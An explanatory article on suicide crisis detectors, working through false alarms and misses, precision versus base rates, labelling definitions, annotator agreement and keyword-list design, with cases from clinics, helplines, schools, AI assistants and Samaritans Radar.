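# Keyword-based crisis detection and the cost of missed and false alarms

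## What a crisis detector does and the two ways it errs

A crisis detector is a rule or model that raises an alarm when it finds signs in a text that the writer may be suicidal or harming themselves. The simplest kind is a keyword list, which triggers the alarm when any listed word or phrase appears. A learned detector gives the text a risk score instead. It may be a model trained on labelled examples or a general language model following instructions. Researchers call the task suicidal ideation detection, "suicidal ideation" being the clinical term for thoughts of suicide. *Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods from hand-built word lists to neural networks.

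Organisations use these tools largely because they receive more messages than staff can read in time. In 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline responded to only about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of incoming texts, as Swaminathan, López and colleagues note in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (2023). Many services also answer messages in order of arrival, so an urgent message can wait behind routine ones.

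Two invented messages show why the job is hard:

> If this meeting runs over again I'm going to kill myself lol

> I found someone who'll take the dog. Thank you all for being so patient with me. Look after Mum.

Most readers would take the first as grumbling and worry about the second. A keyword list that contains "kill myself" flags the joke, which is a false alarm, or false positive, and overlooks the farewell, which is a miss, or false negative. Editing the list does not help much. Adding "thank you all" would catch the farewell but also flag a great many ordinary emails, and deleting "kill myself" would prevent the false alarm but miss people who mean it.

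Companies ran into both errors early. Facebook (2018) began with phrases that experts associated with suicide, but found simple rules inadequate because, for example, a user might complain about homework in words much like those of the joke above. GoGuardian, which sells monitoring software to schools, got thousands of extraneous alerts from keyword matching, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018). Google had a problem with missed alarms when it first showed a helpline number above search results. Heussner (2010), in *Google 'Suicide' Search Feature Offers Lifeline*, reported that "I want to die" brought up the number but "I want to end my life" did not. A spokesman explained that the company had tried to pick only searches that signalled an immediate crisis. That is a reasonable aim, but the second phrase sounds at least as urgent as the first.

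### Where detectors run and who reads the alarm

In clinics, detectors scan health-record notes and patient messages, and a clinician or crisis worker reads the alarms. Swaminathan and colleagues built a system for a large US telehealth provider that posts each flagged message to a chat channel, where crisis specialists read it and record whether the flag was appropriate. The daily median time until specialists saw a flagged message was 8 to 13 minutes. Before the system went live, patients had waited over nine hours on average for a response. The difference is only a rough estimate of the improvement, because the first figure is a median and the second is an average from an internal analysis, but waits almost certainly got shorter.

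On social media, the person who reads a flagged post is usually a company employee. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes one team, Community Operations, that reviews posts flagged by either a worried friend or a model. The team can send the poster support resources or ask emergency services to make a wellness check. Instagram also alerts a parent when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm, if the family has turned on parental supervision. In a Chinese study, *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, the researchers sent a direct message offering support to every microblogger their model had flagged, and counsellors answered those who replied.

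In helpline triage, people are already waiting to talk, so an alarm changes the order of the queue. At Crisis Text Line, a US text-message service, an algorithm moves texters at high risk to the front and a volunteer counsellor takes the conversation, according to the service's *Detecting Crisis*.

Thousands of US school districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices, and the alerts can go to school officials and police (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Associated Press). Gaggle also employs human reviewers who decide which flagged items reach a school (Education Week, 2021).

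A search engine's alarm is a helpline number shown beside the results, and only the searcher sees it. Google later added a language model to its original triggers, explaining that people in crisis search in many ways and that their need is not always obvious.

AI assistants began with the same device. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a crisis banner, a notice with helpline details that only the user sees. A separate detection system places it in the conversation. OpenAI has added human review for the most serious cases. In May, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, trained staff review the situation and decide whether to notify that person.

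### Counting the errors

Suppose a service receives 1,000 messages and 20 of them disclose suicidal thoughts. Its detector flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. Every message falls into one of four cells.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 16 caught | 4 misses | 20 |
| Any other message | 49 false alarms | 931 correctly left alone | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

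Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that raise an alarm, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Some papers instead report the false-negative rate, the share of true cases that raise no alarm, which here is 20%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that raise no alarm, here 931 of 980, or 95%.

Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are true cases. The detector raised 65 alarms and 16 were right, so its precision is about 25%. The person who has to open the alarms notices this first, because about three out of four lead to nothing. Precision is low despite 95% specificity because true cases are rare. The detector wrongly flags 5% of the 980 non-cases, which is 49 false alarms, and correctly flags 80% of the 20 true cases, which is 16.

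A "true case" in the table is a message of the kind the detector is meant to find, whatever the writer goes on to do. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Flagging someone who discloses suicidal thoughts is therefore not a false alarm just because that person lives. Anthropic built its classifier to flag fictional scenarios centred on suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, so a novelist who gets the banner while writing such a scenario counts as a correct detection by the company's definition.

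Researchers often want one score for ranking detectors, and many use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

The detector in the table has an F1 of 0.38. A detector that catches only 5 of the 20 disclosures and raises one false alarm has the same F1. It misses 15 people while the first misses 4, but a buyer cannot see this difference from the score alone.

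Plain accuracy, the share of all messages that the detector sorts correctly, is a worse measure. The detector in the table gets 947 of 1,000 right, or 94.7%. A detector that never raises an alarm would score higher, at 98%, because it would get all 980 ordinary messages right while missing all 20 crisis messages.

Published accuracy figures are hard to use when few texters are at imminent risk. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reported that a learned model could tell texters at imminent risk from the rest with 90.2% accuracy. If fewer than about one texter in ten was at imminent risk, a program that flagged nobody would have scored higher. More usefully, the same post reports that in a sample of over 45,000 conversations, the model raised 52% fewer false alarms than the previous version and had a 13% lower miss rate. The model therefore improved much more on false alarms than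 on misses, but because these are relative changes, a reader cannot work out from them how many texters it still missed. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) compared two models' miss rates on data from a regional crisis text service, which is closer to what a helpline needs to know.

### What moves the numbers

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all messages that are true cases, which is 2% in the table. If 200 of the 1,000 messages were disclosures, and sensitivity and specificity stayed at 80% and 95%, the detector would catch 160 of them and raise 40 false alarms. Its precision would rise from 25% to 80%. A precision figure from a helpline, where many texters are in crisis, is therefore a poor guide to how the same model would do on school essays.

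Base rates in live services can be lower than the invented 2%. In Swaminathan and colleagues' live test, from October 2022, about 0.55% of the 102,471 messages were crises, a category that also included domestic violence and thoughts of killing others. The keyword list that formed the first stage of their system had a specificity of 91% and a precision of 5.7%, so staff would have opened about 18 alarms for each real crisis if the list had worked alone. Its reported sensitivity was 99.3%, but a table in the same paper shows that the list missed 28 crisis messages and caught 529, which gives a sensitivity of 95%.

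A statistical model then estimated the probability that each message flagged by the list was a crisis, and the two together reached a precision of 66% with a sensitivity of 97.5%. In a two-stage detector like this one, a sensitive first filter passes its alarms to a more precise second stage.

Any detector that produces a score needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. No threshold can eliminate both errors if some harmless messages, such as jokes, score higher than some real crisis messages, such as farewells. Swaminathan and colleagues set their threshold at 0.01, so that even an estimated one-in-a-hundred chance of a crisis was enough to raise an alarm. The right setting depends on the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error.

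A detector's specificity depends on the non-crisis messages it is tested on, so a specificity figure needs a description of those messages. The same telehealth system had a specificity of 12% in an earlier test on 481 stored messages, but at least 99% on every day of the live month. The researchers had filled the earlier test with messages from the seven days before a recorded crisis. They argue that patients' ordinary messages in such a week resemble crisis messages far more than a note of thanks for an appointment does. When they removed ordinary messages from the live data until crises were as common as in the earlier test, a measure of how well the model ranks crises above other messages dropped from 0.98 to 0.82, the same value as in the earlier test.

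Misses are also much harder to count than false alarms, which reach staff as alerts. To find the misses, somebody has to read the messages that raised no alarm. The telehealth provider could do this because its staff routinely reviewed unflagged messages, but schools seldom can. Lurye describes a records request to the district of Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. That puts precision a little above one third, for alerts that covered nudity and violence as well as self-harm. Sensitivity can't be calculated from an alert log like this one, because the log omits the messages that raised no alarm.

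### One name for very different errors

All 49 false alarms count equally in the table, but the harm they do depends on what happens after the alarm. A Claude user who sees an unneeded crisis banner can dismiss it, and it stays away for about two hours. Anthropic says it would rather offer support that someone does not need than miss a person who could use it, and that preference is easy to defend when a false alarm only means dismissing a banner.

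A false alarm does more harm when it sends a notice to a third party. Meta acknowledges in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) that some parents will hear from Instagram when there is no real cause for concern. The company requires several searches within a short period before it alerts parents, partly because too many needless notices would make all of them less useful. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice to a trusted contact may not reflect exactly what the user is going through. It leaves chat details out of the notice and has a person review every case before sending one.

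Some alarms lead to calls to emergency responders or the authorities. Facebook was contacting emergency responders about ten times a day because of its detector, which it had not deployed in Europe, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to the police. Some school systems do involve the authorities. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and Lurye reports that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law that permits psychiatric examination without consent. The count does not show how many of those students were in danger. Any who were not had a psychiatric examination against their will because of a false alarm.

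## Deciding what the detector should find and labelling examples

A learned detector reproduces the judgments in its labelled examples, and testers count any detector's errors by comparing its output with labels. Someone therefore has to decide first what counts as a true case. Researchers and companies use at least three definitions, often without saying which. A case may be a text that mentions suicide, a person who is disclosing suicidal thoughts now, or a person who will later attempt suicide.

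The table applies the first two definitions to some invented examples.

| Text | Mentions suicide | Writer discloses current suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| A news report about a celebrity's suicide | Yes | No |
| "I tried to kill myself in 2019. So glad I'm still here." | Yes | No |
| "My friend keeps talking about suicide. What do I say to her?" | Yes | No |
| A chapter of a novel in which the hero plans his suicide | Yes | No |
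| "I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up." | No | Yes |

A detector that correctly identified mentions in all five messages would be wrong about all five if a helpline used it to find people in distress. The table has no column for future attempts because nobody can tell from the text who will make one. The novelist might attempt suicide next year, and the writer of the last message might never do so.

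Published datasets differ most from the table in how they label past attempts. *RSD-15K* (2025), a social-media dataset, gives any post that mentions a previous attempt the label "Attempt", whatever its author feels now, and counts worry about a friend as no risk. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) also puts past attempts among the suicidal posts, and puts talk of a celebrity's suicide among the rest. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past behaviour is the strongest predictor of suicide, which is a reason to label posts this way if the aim is to predict future attempts. But a detector trained on these labels will raise alarms about people who are celebrating their recovery.

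Annotators sometimes also grade a post's harm to readers. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) contrasts its own labels, which grade the author's risk, with those of a Korean dataset that grades how harmful the content is. A post that glorifies suicide may endanger readers even though its author is safe. Someone who writes that they wish not to wake up may be at risk even though the post is harmless to readers.

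### The range of severity

The clinical range begins with self-injury without suicidal intent, which people may use to relieve acute emotional pain. In passive ideation, which comes next, a person wishes to be dead but does not think of ending their life. In active ideation they do think of it, and they may then form a plan, intend to carry it out, prepare for it and make an attempt. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people move along this range in both directions, sometimes within one conversation.

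A suicide attempt differs from other self-injury in that the person intends to die. Texts often don't state intent. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* (Edgcomb, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a classification, which it adapted for hospital records, with a category for self-injury with unknown intent.

Clinicians commonly grade severity with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). Its questions start with the wish to be dead and move on to thoughts of suicide, then to method, intent and plan. Separate questions cover suicidal behaviour. An annotator has to label a message from its text alone, whereas a clinician can ask again when an answer is vague.

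Dataset builders have therefore cut the scale down for written posts. Krishnan and colleagues use four levels, each tied to a response:

- Indicator: the post mentions suicide but gives no clear sign of risk to its author. It calls for no individual response beyond making resources available.
- Ideation: the author expresses hopelessness, a wish not to exist or vague thoughts of death. A clinician would make a safety plan with the person and schedule a follow-up.
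- Behavior: the author has active suicidal thoughts with signs such as considering a method or having access to one. This calls for prompt evaluation.
- Attempt: the author describes a past or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis. The researchers treat this level as a psychiatric emergency.

Datasets can define the same level names differently. In *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), "Indicator" covers every post with no explicit expression about suicide. A post about feeling hopeless and like a burden could be labelled Indicator under that definition, while Krishnan and colleagues would label it Ideation. Merging the two datasets because their level names match will therefore train a model on conflicting labels for similar posts.

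Staff cannot tell from a yes-or-no detector which response is needed. Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers use to flag content that breaks policy, on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people struggling with suicidal thoughts. The tool separated the two lower risk levels from the two upper ones well, with an F1 of 0.86, but its average F1 across all four levels was only 0.40 because it put too many posts in the top level. Language models given written clinical definitions of the levels reached an average of 0.56. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and labelled the posts, so part of the gain may be agreement with that psychiatrist in particular.

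### Why predicting deaths is a different task

A second reader can check whether a message discloses suicidal thoughts. But researchers who want to know whether the writer will attempt suicide have to wait, or link old records to later hospital visits and deaths.

In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had good overall accuracy, but most also had a precision of 1% or less in predicting suicide deaths.

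Newer machine-learning methods have not solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, the models flagged 45% of the people who died by suicide, with a specificity of 95%. Precision was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. Sensitivity for self-harm was 46% in cohort studies and 82% in case-control studies, in which researchers choose how many cases to include. The paper warns that the case-control design overestimates accuracy.

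False alarms far outnumber correct ones mainly because suicide is rare. Spittal and colleagues put its rate in the general population at 0.01% a year, or 100 deaths per million people. A model with the pooled sensitivity and specificity would flag 45 of those 100 people and miss the other 55. It would also flag about 50,000 people who would not die by suicide, or roughly 1,100 for each person correctly flagged.

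Patients in mental health care have a higher base rate, but the problem remains. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, an older study of health records, the 5% of specialist visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths. Only 0.26% of patients with those scores died by suicide within 90 days.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They found serious flaws in the field, where researchers had tested only 14 of 167 models on outside data, but they also identified five models that performed well in such tests. The two reviews disagree partly because they judge models by different measures. Seyedsalehi and colleagues ask whether a model ranks patients well and gives accurate probabilities. Spittal and colleagues ask how many alarms would be right and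 how many cases would be missed, which matters more for a crisis detector. A model can correctly estimate a patient's risk at 2%, which may help a clinician plan care, but if it raised an alarm for every such patient, 98 of every 100 alarms would be wrong.

Clinicians also find it hard to predict suicide attempts. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment*, a study of 1,818 patients, clinicians' assessments had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 for attempts within six months. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who attempts suicide gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5.

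A service that scans messages should therefore look for people who disclose suicidal thoughts, since disclosure is enough reason to offer help. It should not present its alarms as forecasts.

### Where the labels come from

Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, write that a structured interview with a clinician is usually the best evidence of a person's mental state. They accept validated questionnaires as an alternative, but caution that people may lack insight into their own state and that a depression questionnaire may pick up general distress. A questionnaire score also describes a person on a certain day, so an annotator can't use it to determine which of that person's messages is a disclosure.

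Interviews are expensive, and many researchers never meet the people whose words they study. *Applications of Large Language Models in the Field of Suicide Prevention*, a review of 43 studies by Holmes, Tang and colleagues, found that social media was the most common source of training data. Clinicians can read and label such posts, but this is slow, so researchers often use a stand-in label, which is an easily collected fact that they hope correlates with the condition.

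Researchers often use posting in a suicide forum as a stand-in for suicidal ideation. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) examined the posting histories of 150 r/SuicideWatch users and found that 84% explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute personal crisis in their first post there. I would guess that most shortcuts are less accurate, but a model trained on forum membership alone would still learn from many posts by worried friends and people offering support.

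Krishnan and colleagues found no clear sign of personal risk in 127 of their 516 posts from the same forum. They had sought out posts at both ends of the range, so this share is not an estimate for the whole forum.

Diagnosis codes in health records have the opposite weakness, since they miss many true cases. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) cites a primary-care estimate that codes capture about 3% of suicidal ideation and 19% of attempts. Codes do better in emergency departments, where Edgcomb and colleagues compared them with clinicians' reading of the full notes for 600 visits by children aged 10 to 17. The codes missed 29% of the children with self-injury or suicidal thoughts, and the reason for the visit recorded on arrival missed 54%. Detection was worse for boys than girls, and for preteens than adolescents. A model trained only on the codes could miss the same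 kinds of cases.

Labels made by reading clinical notes can be wrong in less obvious ways. Garg and colleagues examined ScAN, a dataset of 12,759 hospital notes. One annotator labelled the notes, and a physician reviewed 2.6% of them. Garg and colleagues found that 27.8% of the passages labelled as present ideation contained wording that pointed to the past. The developers of a companion model also merged "unsure" with "negative" for suicide attempts, so a note that left intent open was counted the same as one that ruled it out. Garg and colleagues expect models to repeat these confusions, but they did not train one to test this.

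The clearest test of stand-in labels concerns schizophrenia rather than suicide. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained three models, each on a different stand-in label, and a fourth on patients with a clinical diagnosis. They then tested all four on patients and healthy volunteers whose data had not been used in training.

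| Label used in training | AUC on data of the same kind | AUC on unseen patients and volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation's account | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| States a diagnosis publicly | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| States a diagnosis that clinicians judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Has a clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model that scored highest on data like its training data did worst on patients. It relied on words such as "stigma" and "mental health", which are common among the campaigners, carers and professionals who follow mental health accounts. It identified only 10% of the patients and flagged more than half of the healthy volunteers.

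The exact figures are not very reliable, because the final test had only 20 patients and 9 volunteers. Part of the drop may also be due to the change of platform, since the stand-in models were trained on Twitter data and almost all the patient data came from Facebook. Still, Ernala and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust a high score on stand-in labels until the model has been tested on people whose condition clinicians have assessed.

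### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when cases are rare. Two annotators who each mark a random 2% of messages as crises will agree on about 96% of all messages, nearly always because both said no. If two annotators who each mark 2% of messages agree on 97%, their kappa is only about 0.23.

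Labellers with relevant training seem to agree with each other more. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports agreement for a Reddit dataset in which readers rated users' suicide risk on four levels. On a measure similar to kappa, four experts scored 0.81 and crowd workers 0.55. In *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media*, a computer science lecturer and four students scored 0.56. Language models are not an easy substitute for trained labellers. The 17 models that labelled Chinese group chats for *SuiChat-CN* (2026) had a kappa of 0.42.

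Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. In *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021), the same four psychiatrists agreed better on single posts (0.88) than on users' whole histories (0.79). Edgcomb and colleagues found that reviewers of the children's records disagreed in 2 of 600 visits about whether there was self-injury or suicidal thinking, but in 15 about its type.

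Annotators can also reach agreement by discussing their differences. In *Reading Between the Signs* (2025), a study of an adolescent forum, two people labelled 100 posts with a kappa of 0.66. Discussion raised it to 1.00, but that does not show whether a third person would have agreed with them. Krishnan and colleagues ran a harder test by giving two outside psychiatrists the written rules with no training. On 20 posts, neither differed from the original labels by more than one level. Twenty posts is a small sample, though, and the other 496 labels depend on one reader's judgement. Where readers disagree, some of a model's apparent errors will be posts whose correct label is disputed.

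### A short labelling rule

A service that wants to reach people who are struggling now could give its annotators this rule:

A message counts if the writer reports their own self-injury, wish to be dead, or suicidal thoughts or acts, now or in the past month. Its grade is the most serious level the words support. Older attempts and worries about someone else get their own labels. If careful readers could disagree about a message, labellers should mark it "unclear" and change that to "no" only after a second reading.

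The one-month limit is a judgment call, but annotators need some limit. Three invented messages show the rule at work.

> Three years ago today I tried to end my life. Made pancakes with the kids this morning.

This is labelled as an older attempt and does not count as a current disclosure. Under the *RSD-15K* rules it would be an "Attempt".

> My flatmate says everyone would be better off without him. Some days I know what he means.

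The annotator labels the first sentence as worry about someone else. The second might express sympathy or the writer's own passive ideation, so the annotator also marks the message "unclear" and a second person reads it.

> I hurt myself again last night. I'm not suicidal, I just couldn't cope.

This message counts, and is labelled as self-injury without suicidal intent. The ScAN dataset would leave it out because it excludes such self-injury by design. A clinician could ask whether the writer is understating things, but the annotator grades only what the message supports.

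## Building a keyword list, and where it fails

A keyword list is usually the quickest detector to build once a service has decided what counts as a case. The builder picks a few seed phrases, adds related terms, writes rules for mentions that should not count, and tests the result on labelled text.

Good seed terms match how people write, which can be hard to guess. For *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database*, Fernandes, Dutta and colleagues (2018) needed terms for suicide attempts in psychiatric notes. They took some from published studies and clinicians' suggestions, and found others by reading 150 documents about patients with a recorded attempt.

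A program can help expand a keyword list. Bejan, Ripperger and colleagues started with only two seed words, "suicide" and "suicidal", in *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing* (2022). They trained word2vec, a program that gives similar numerical codes to words used in similar contexts, on 10 million clinical notes. The words closest to the seeds, such as "ideation" and "self-harm", became new seeds, and the researchers repeated the search. They then reviewed the candidates by hand and built phrases such as "wanting to end his life".

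People need to check the program's suggestions by hand because they can be far too broad. The program also suggested "thoughts", which on its own would flag an enormous number of harmless notes.

Builders who already have labelled posts can let the labels suggest terms. Ji and colleagues mention a list of symptom words that researchers drew from labelled tweets using pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word and a "risky" label, the formula is:

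PMI = log (share of risky posts containing the word ÷ share of all posts containing the word)

A word that occurs in 6% of risky posts and 2% of all posts has a ratio of 3, so it is a good candidate. A word like "the" has a ratio near 1 and a PMI near zero.

### A short list and six sentences

Suppose a service wants to find people who are disclosing suicidal thoughts now, and its keyword list contains "suicide", "suicidal", "kill myself", "want to die" and "end my life". The table shows the list's results on six invented sentences.

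| Kind | Sentence | True case? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | "I've felt low all week, but I'm not suicidal." | No | False alarm |
| Family history | "My grandfather died by suicide before I was born." | No | False alarm |
| Idiom | "I just called my teacher Mum. I want to die." | No | False alarm |
| Song lyric | "This chorus is stuck in my head: I'd end my life for one more dance." | No | False alarm |
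| Misspelling | "i want to kil myslef" | Yes | Miss |
| Plain disclosure | "I want to end my life." | Yes | Caught |

The list raises five alarms, four of them false, and misses one of the two disclosures, so its precision is 20% and its sensitivity is 50%. Those rates would not hold in a live service because these sentences are deliberately difficult, but the examples show which errors a builder can fix.

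A rule for negation would cancel the first alarm, and a rule about who the sentence describes would cancel the second. Accepting words that are a letter or two off would catch the misspelling. The improved list would raise four alarms, two of them correct, and miss nobody.

The idiom and the lyric would still set it off, because someone in crisis might use the same words. Quotation marks sometimes identify a lyric, but many people leave them out. Some people also quote a song because it describes how they feel, so a rule that ignored all lyrics would miss some people in crisis.

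### Rules for negation, speaker and time

A simple negation rule finds a listed phrase and cancels the alarm if a cue such as "denies", "no" or "without" appears a few words before it. Better rules ignore the cue if a stop word, such as "but", comes between it and the phrase. In the note "Denies low mood but reports suicidal ideation", "denies" applies only to the low mood, and "but" keeps the rule from cancelling the alarm on "suicidal ideation".

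Negative words don't always express a denial. A crude rule that treats "can't" as a sign of denial would miss the disclosure in "I can't stop thinking about suicide". The builder can make an exception for "can't stop", but has to think of it first or find it in testing.

Rules for identifying the person and the time being described work in much the same way. Cues such as "my brother" or "family history of" indicate the person, and cues such as "in 2019" or "as a teenager" indicate the time. For suicide attempts, Fernandes and colleagues used software that includes ConText, a set of handwritten rules covering negation, time and whether the text is about someone other than the patient.

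These rules can also cause misses. A speaker rule that cancels any alarm in a sentence containing "my brother" would miss "My brother died by suicide and I want to die too." Time rules are safer if they label older attempts separately, as the labelling rule in the previous section does, so that staff can still see them.

### What a clinician wrote down

Clinical notes contain many denials because clinicians routinely ask about suicide and record the answer. "Denies suicidal ideation" may appear in a patient's notes after every appointment. Templates add more false alarms, since a heading such as "Past suicide attempts" puts the words into the record even if nothing is written under it.

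Fernandes and colleagues worked with the records of a south London mental health trust, which cover about 250,000 patients. Their rule for ideation flagged a sentence if it contained a form of "suicidal ideation" and no term from either of two negation dictionaries. They tested it on 500 passages containing the phrase, of which 302 recorded that the patient had experienced suicidal ideation. The rule found 265 of the 302, a sensitivity of 87.8%. It wrongly flagged 24 of the other 198, which gives a precision of 91.7%.

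Flagging all 500 passages would have given a precision of only 60%. The negation dictionaries removed 174 false alarms but also made the rule miss 37 true cases. For example, a negation rule that covers the whole sentence would cancel the match in "Has suicidal ideation but denies any plan."

However, the 87.8% applies only to passages that contain the phrase. A note saying that a patient "wants to end her life" would not be tested, so it could not count as a miss. Fernandes and colleagues defend their narrow search by arguing that "suicidal ideation" is the standard clinical term and that a longer list risks more false alarms.

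They did use a longer list for suicide attempts, and a learned model that judged each match in context. In an early check of 100 passages, the detector's precision was 66.7%, largely because it misclassified headings and questionnaire items such as "Have you ever attempted suicide?" as real attempts. The researchers added a filter to remove these. In the final test, the detector caught 381 of 388 attempts, a sensitivity of 98.2%, with a precision of 82.8%.

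That precision is less impressive than it looks, because 388 of the 500 test passages recorded real attempts, and flagging every passage would have given a precision of 77.6%. The detector raised false alarms on 79 of the 112 passages that did not record an attempt.

Bejan and colleagues ranked patients instead of giving each a yes or no. They searched more than 200 million notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, treating all of a patient's notes as one long document. Each search term got a weight for each patient:

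weight = times the term appears in the patient's notes × log (all patients ÷ patients whose notes contain the term)

The second factor gives rarer terms more weight. Using natural logarithms, a term that appears five times in one patient's notes has a weight of about 23 if it appears in 1% of all patients' notes, and about 3.5 if it appears in half of them. The system ranked patients by how closely their weights matched the search.

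The search retrieved 187,047 patients for suicidal ideation, but for half of them every mention was negated. For suicide attempts, the share was only 5%. Bejan and colleagues attribute the difference to screening. Clinicians mostly write about ideation after asking a routine question, and the answer is often no, whereas they tend to write about an attempt when treating the patient for it or for related problems.

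Reviewers read the full records of the top 200 patients in each ranking and found a precision of 98.5% for ideation and 96.5% for attempts. But the top 200 are the strongest matches, and they make up only about 0.1% of the patients retrieved for ideation. The researchers estimated that precision stayed at 90% for about the first 1,300 patients and at 80% for about the first 5,800, even after they removed patients with only negated mentions and used diagnosis codes to help estimate it. The ranking works well for assembling a group of research patients, but a clinic that acted on the whole list would get very many false alarms.

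Both systems find only what a clinician wrote down, so they have nothing to match if a patient hides suicidal thoughts or the clinician does not ask about them or does not record the answer. Both studies looked for any history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, but a crisis service needs to know about new ones. Bejan and colleagues acknowledge that new events are still hard to tell from old ones in the notes.

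### Jokes and slang

Teenagers texting their friends write very differently from clinicians. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) adapted older lists from crisis text lines and online therapy to the way adolescents type. They tested the new list on 171,468 entries, including messages and web searches, from the phones of 22 adolescents at high risk. None of these entries had been used to build the list. Human raters had labelled 749 of them (0.44%) as suicide-related.

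The list had a sensitivity of 86% and a precision of 57%, which implies about 105 misses and 490 false alarms. It beat two of the older lists and GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024 that the researchers had given a few examples. The model had the same sensitivity, but its precision of 36% implies about 1,150 false alarms. This shows that a list fitted to its users can do better than a small general model, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

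The list did worse with younger children at lower risk. Only 34 of their 54,221 entries were suicide-related, and F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40. Bloom and colleagues think the lower base rate is the likely reason.

Entries that the list correctly flagged as suicide-related were often not disclosures, because the category included jokes, insults and worries about friends. Staff read all 8,247 entries flagged in one group of adolescents and judged 4,399 to be suicide-related. An estimated 20.2% of those were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% were sincere statements of the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. If the 14.5% share applies to the whole group, about one alarm in thirteen was such a statement. The proportion of useful alarms would be higher for a service that also wants to find passive ideation.

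### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014 Samaritans, a British helpline charity, launched a free Twitter plug-in called Radar. People who signed up got an email when someone they followed posted a tweet containing a phrase on Radar's list. The charity hoped to give users a second chance to notice a struggling friend.

Researchers at Cardiff University had supplied some of the phrases after studying websites where people express suicidal thoughts. According to PsyPost, an early test with 300 young people led to changes that removed some false alarms, but flippant remarks remained a problem. Some phrases were also very broad. BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* lists "help me" and "depressed" among them, so a tweet asking for help with a printer could have triggered an email.

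Radar spread quickly because each user brought in everyone they followed. Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014) reported that 3,000 people had activated it within days and that it was tracking 1.64 million accounts, or nearly 550 per user. The Register's *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you* (2014) described how its reporter set off an alert with a joke, and warned that users would start ignoring the emails if too many were wrong. Digiday, crediting The Register, reported that 4% of flagged tweets proved genuine. That figure is second-hand and deserves little weight, though low precision would not be surprising with phrases like these.

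Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days and closed it permanently in March 2015. It explained the decision mostly in terms of privacy and safety. Samaritans had not told people that Radar was monitoring their tweets or asked for their consent. Critics feared that people would stop writing about their distress, and that bullies would sign up to learn when a target was most vulnerable. A more accurate keyword list would not have resolved these objections, and it would have helped bullies tell more reliably when a target was vulnerable.

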